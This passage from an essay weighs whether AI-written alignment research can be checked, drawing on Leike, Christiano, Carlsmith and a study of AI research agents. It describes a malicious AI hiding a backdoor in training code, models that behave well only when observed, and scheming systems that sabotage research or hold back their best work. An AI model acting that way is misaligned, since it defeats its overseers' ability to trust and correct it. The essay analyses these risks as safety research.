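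His best argument is that leaving the research to people has the same problem. If good alignment research were no easier to recognise than to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. Under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, the commenter who cited the history of cryptography replies that people would be more likely to accept a bad proposal than to reject a good one. Another commenter says that we rely on the honesty of human authors. A person's proposal may contain honest mistakes, but it's unlikely that anyone selected it to look safe when it isn't.

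### Work that is meant to deceive

Leike accepts that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. His example is an attack that uses the random numbers involved in training an AI model. Somebody who controls those numbers can plant a hidden behaviour in the finished model without changing anything else. If a malicious AI system wrote training code containing this attack, a reviewer who had never heard of it could read the code and miss the flaw.

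An honest system can cause trouble too if it can't explain what it knows. Leike imagines an AI system that predicts the body's chemistry very accurately and uses this to design a drug, but can't say why the drug works. Human trials could reveal harm that appears within a few years, but not very slow side effects. His general answer is to reject work that comes without evidence, even if it's right, and ask people to do the task instead. The crude checker that rejects every program with a loop follows the same policy, which could throw away a lot of valuable work if the best work is the hardest to explain.

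Leike thinks this drawback may be acceptable. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, he says that avoiding false passes matters much more than avoiding false rejections, since a computer can always produce more proposals. The baker could accept losing a good recipe for the same reason. Leike adds that people without AI help probably couldn't avoid approving bad proposals. He has more hope for people with AI critics, who would only need to be better at evaluating proposals than people with AI help are at producing them.

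Another objection is that a system that can do alignment research can also speed up work on making AI more capable, because most alignment research is ordinary machine-learning work. Leike replies that companies will automate machine-learning research anyway, and that they can then shift computing power from capabilities research to alignment research more easily than they could find and train more human experts. This would allow companies to put safety first, but wouldn't ensure that they do.

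### Counting the persuasive proposals

A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* uses a counting argument to argue that a human reviewer's approval isn't enough. There are 2^10,000 possible texts that are 10,000 bits long. Perhaps 2^1,000 of them are coherent English, 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2^100 of those proposals are correct. A promising proposal picked at random would then have one chance in 2^100 of being correct, or about one in 10^30.

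Each halving of the candidates counts as one bit of selection, so getting from the promising proposals to the correct ones takes 100 more bits. Choosing only the most promising-looking proposals can't provide those bits, because correct and incorrect proposals look equally promising. The bits have to come from another source, such as a system that tries to tell the truth.

Reviewers would catch more errors with more time. The commenter guesses that 2^250 proposals would survive a day of study by Christiano, 2^200 would survive a month, and 2^150 would survive five years. Even after five years, there would be about 10^15 persuasive proposals for every correct one. These numbers are invented, but the argument depends only on persuasive mistakes vastly outnumbering correct proposals. Another participant in the discussion thinks they must, because being both persuasive and right is a much stricter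 requirement than being persuasive.

Christiano objects that the argument applies just as well to human authors. If it were sound, nearly everything that people write in order to look like good alignment research would be persuasive and wrong, a conclusion he calls "kind of true and kind of not true". He also finds it suspicious that the argument applies equally to any imperfect reviewer, however good, because how well people can evaluate claims about alignment ought to matter a great deal.

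We can't predict which answer someone will give by counting the answers that would pass a check. For example, a teacher might ask for 57 × 68, which is 3,876, but check only that the answer has four digits and ends in 6. There are 900 such numbers. A pupil who just wants to pass can pick one at random, and has a 1 in 900 chance of being correct. A pupil who does the multiplication will nearly always be correct, although the check and the number of wrong answers that would pass it are the same.

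The argument is right that approval can't make a careless or dishonest author reliable, but wrong if it implies that approved work is nearly always bad. The danger depends on how the AI system that wrote the proposal was trained. If its developers trained it to win reviewers' approval, it tends to produce whatever reviewers will approve, whether or not the work is good. Motwani and colleagues found much the same behaviour in a model they trained to write stories using a fixed list of criteria.

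Christiano thinks it depends on how long the evaluation takes. When reviewers look at a proposal only briefly, it's easier to fool them than to do good work. When they take a long time and have well-informed critics to help them, he thinks good work quickly becomes the easier way to pass. This is plainly true in the multiplication example, where a dishonest pupil gains nothing if the teacher works out the whole product. It's less clear for alignment proposals, because nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent of the full multiplication.

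### Trusting the author's method

The participant who defended the counting argument replied to Christiano that a person writing a proposal can observe some of her own thinking and judge whether it was sound. She can also explain her reasoning to other people, who learn more from it than from the proposal alone, because most people find it harder to fake a whole line of thought than a conclusion. AI systems may lack these advantages. An AI system's real reasoning may be so unlike a person's that it can more easily invent an explanation that seems plausible to humans than actually reason that way.

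This is a fair reply to the claim that the two cases are equal, but it changes the argument from one about the number of persuasive mistakes to one about whether people can tell how an AI system reached its conclusion, which researchers can investigate.

Another commenter suggests training the system to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for approval. The system would then have no more reason to fool reviewers than the human researchers did, which would avoid the specific danger in the counting argument. But it would also imitate the researchers' mistakes, and it might learn their writing style without learning how they reason.

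Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about automating alignment research, distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can check the equations or find out who wrote it and how. Most real evaluation combines the two. Researchers can study how an AI model behaves on tasks they can check, examine its internal workings, and then judge whether to trust it on tasks they can't check. This approach fails if the model behaves well only when it detects signs of being observed.

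Carlsmith also argues that the checking can meet a lower standard, because the first automated researchers would only need to match top human experts. People already evaluate work at that level, though they usually have good reason to believe that the experts were trying to get it right.

### Which research can be checked

Christiano and his opponent also disagreed about what makes a field easy to evaluate. Christiano placed alignment research somewhere between mathematics, where recognising good work is much easier than producing it, and fields that rest on complicated judgments. His opponent said that checking is easy in mathematics and physics because people have found exact ways to state what they care about, and that nobody has done this yet for the central ideas of alignment. Christiano replied that good definitions are also easier to recognise than to invent.

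Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" research, a measurement, such as a language model's error in predicting the next piece of text, shows which result is better. In normal science, researchers also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can settle many disagreements with new experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue. He considers humanity's record of evaluating it fairly weak, since disagreements often last for centuries.

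| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A measurement | Making a model cheat less often on a set of test tasks |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and some mathematics | Testing whether debate helps people judge answers |
| Conceptual | Thinking and arguing | Deciding whether a plan would keep a much more capable system safe |

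Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people can evaluate it well enough to automate it. Drug companies and other businesses also want AI systems that do good science, so they will pay for better ways of checking it. Carlsmith warns that those improvements may come too late to help with alignment, and that a mistake in alignment research could do more harm than one elsewhere.

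His plan is to automate experimental research first, then use huge amounts of it to improve the methods for checking conceptual research. Automated researchers could, for example, run thousands of experiments on debate or work out in detail how models produce their answers. This uses the easier kind of checking to make the harder kind more reliable, which seems a better plan than relying on people to become good at judging philosophy.

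The step from one kind to the other is the weak point. Experimenters can show that debate helps people answer questions about a story, because they know the answers. It's harder to show that debate helps people judge a conceptual argument when nobody knows whether the argument is right. Carlsmith acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that researchers could partly rely on lessons from fields with clear answers. He also admits that building the first automated researcher might require conceptual breakthroughs. Such a system couldn't supply those breakthroughs, because it wouldn't exist yet.

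Delegating research to AI systems gets harder if they are *scheming*, or deliberately misleading people to gain power. A scheming system could sabotage its research, hold back its best work, or behave well only on the tasks people can check. People could then rely much less on evidence about how the system behaves.

Experimental research may also be harder to delegate than Carlsmith's categories suggest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished work for the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but they show that agents can complete every technical step without producing research that experts accept.

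It is weaker evidence about whether evaluation takes little effort. The original authors had already worked on the same questions, so they were about as well prepared to judge as anyone could be. People usually delegate research because nobody has done it yet, so their reviewers will have to judge it without that preparation.
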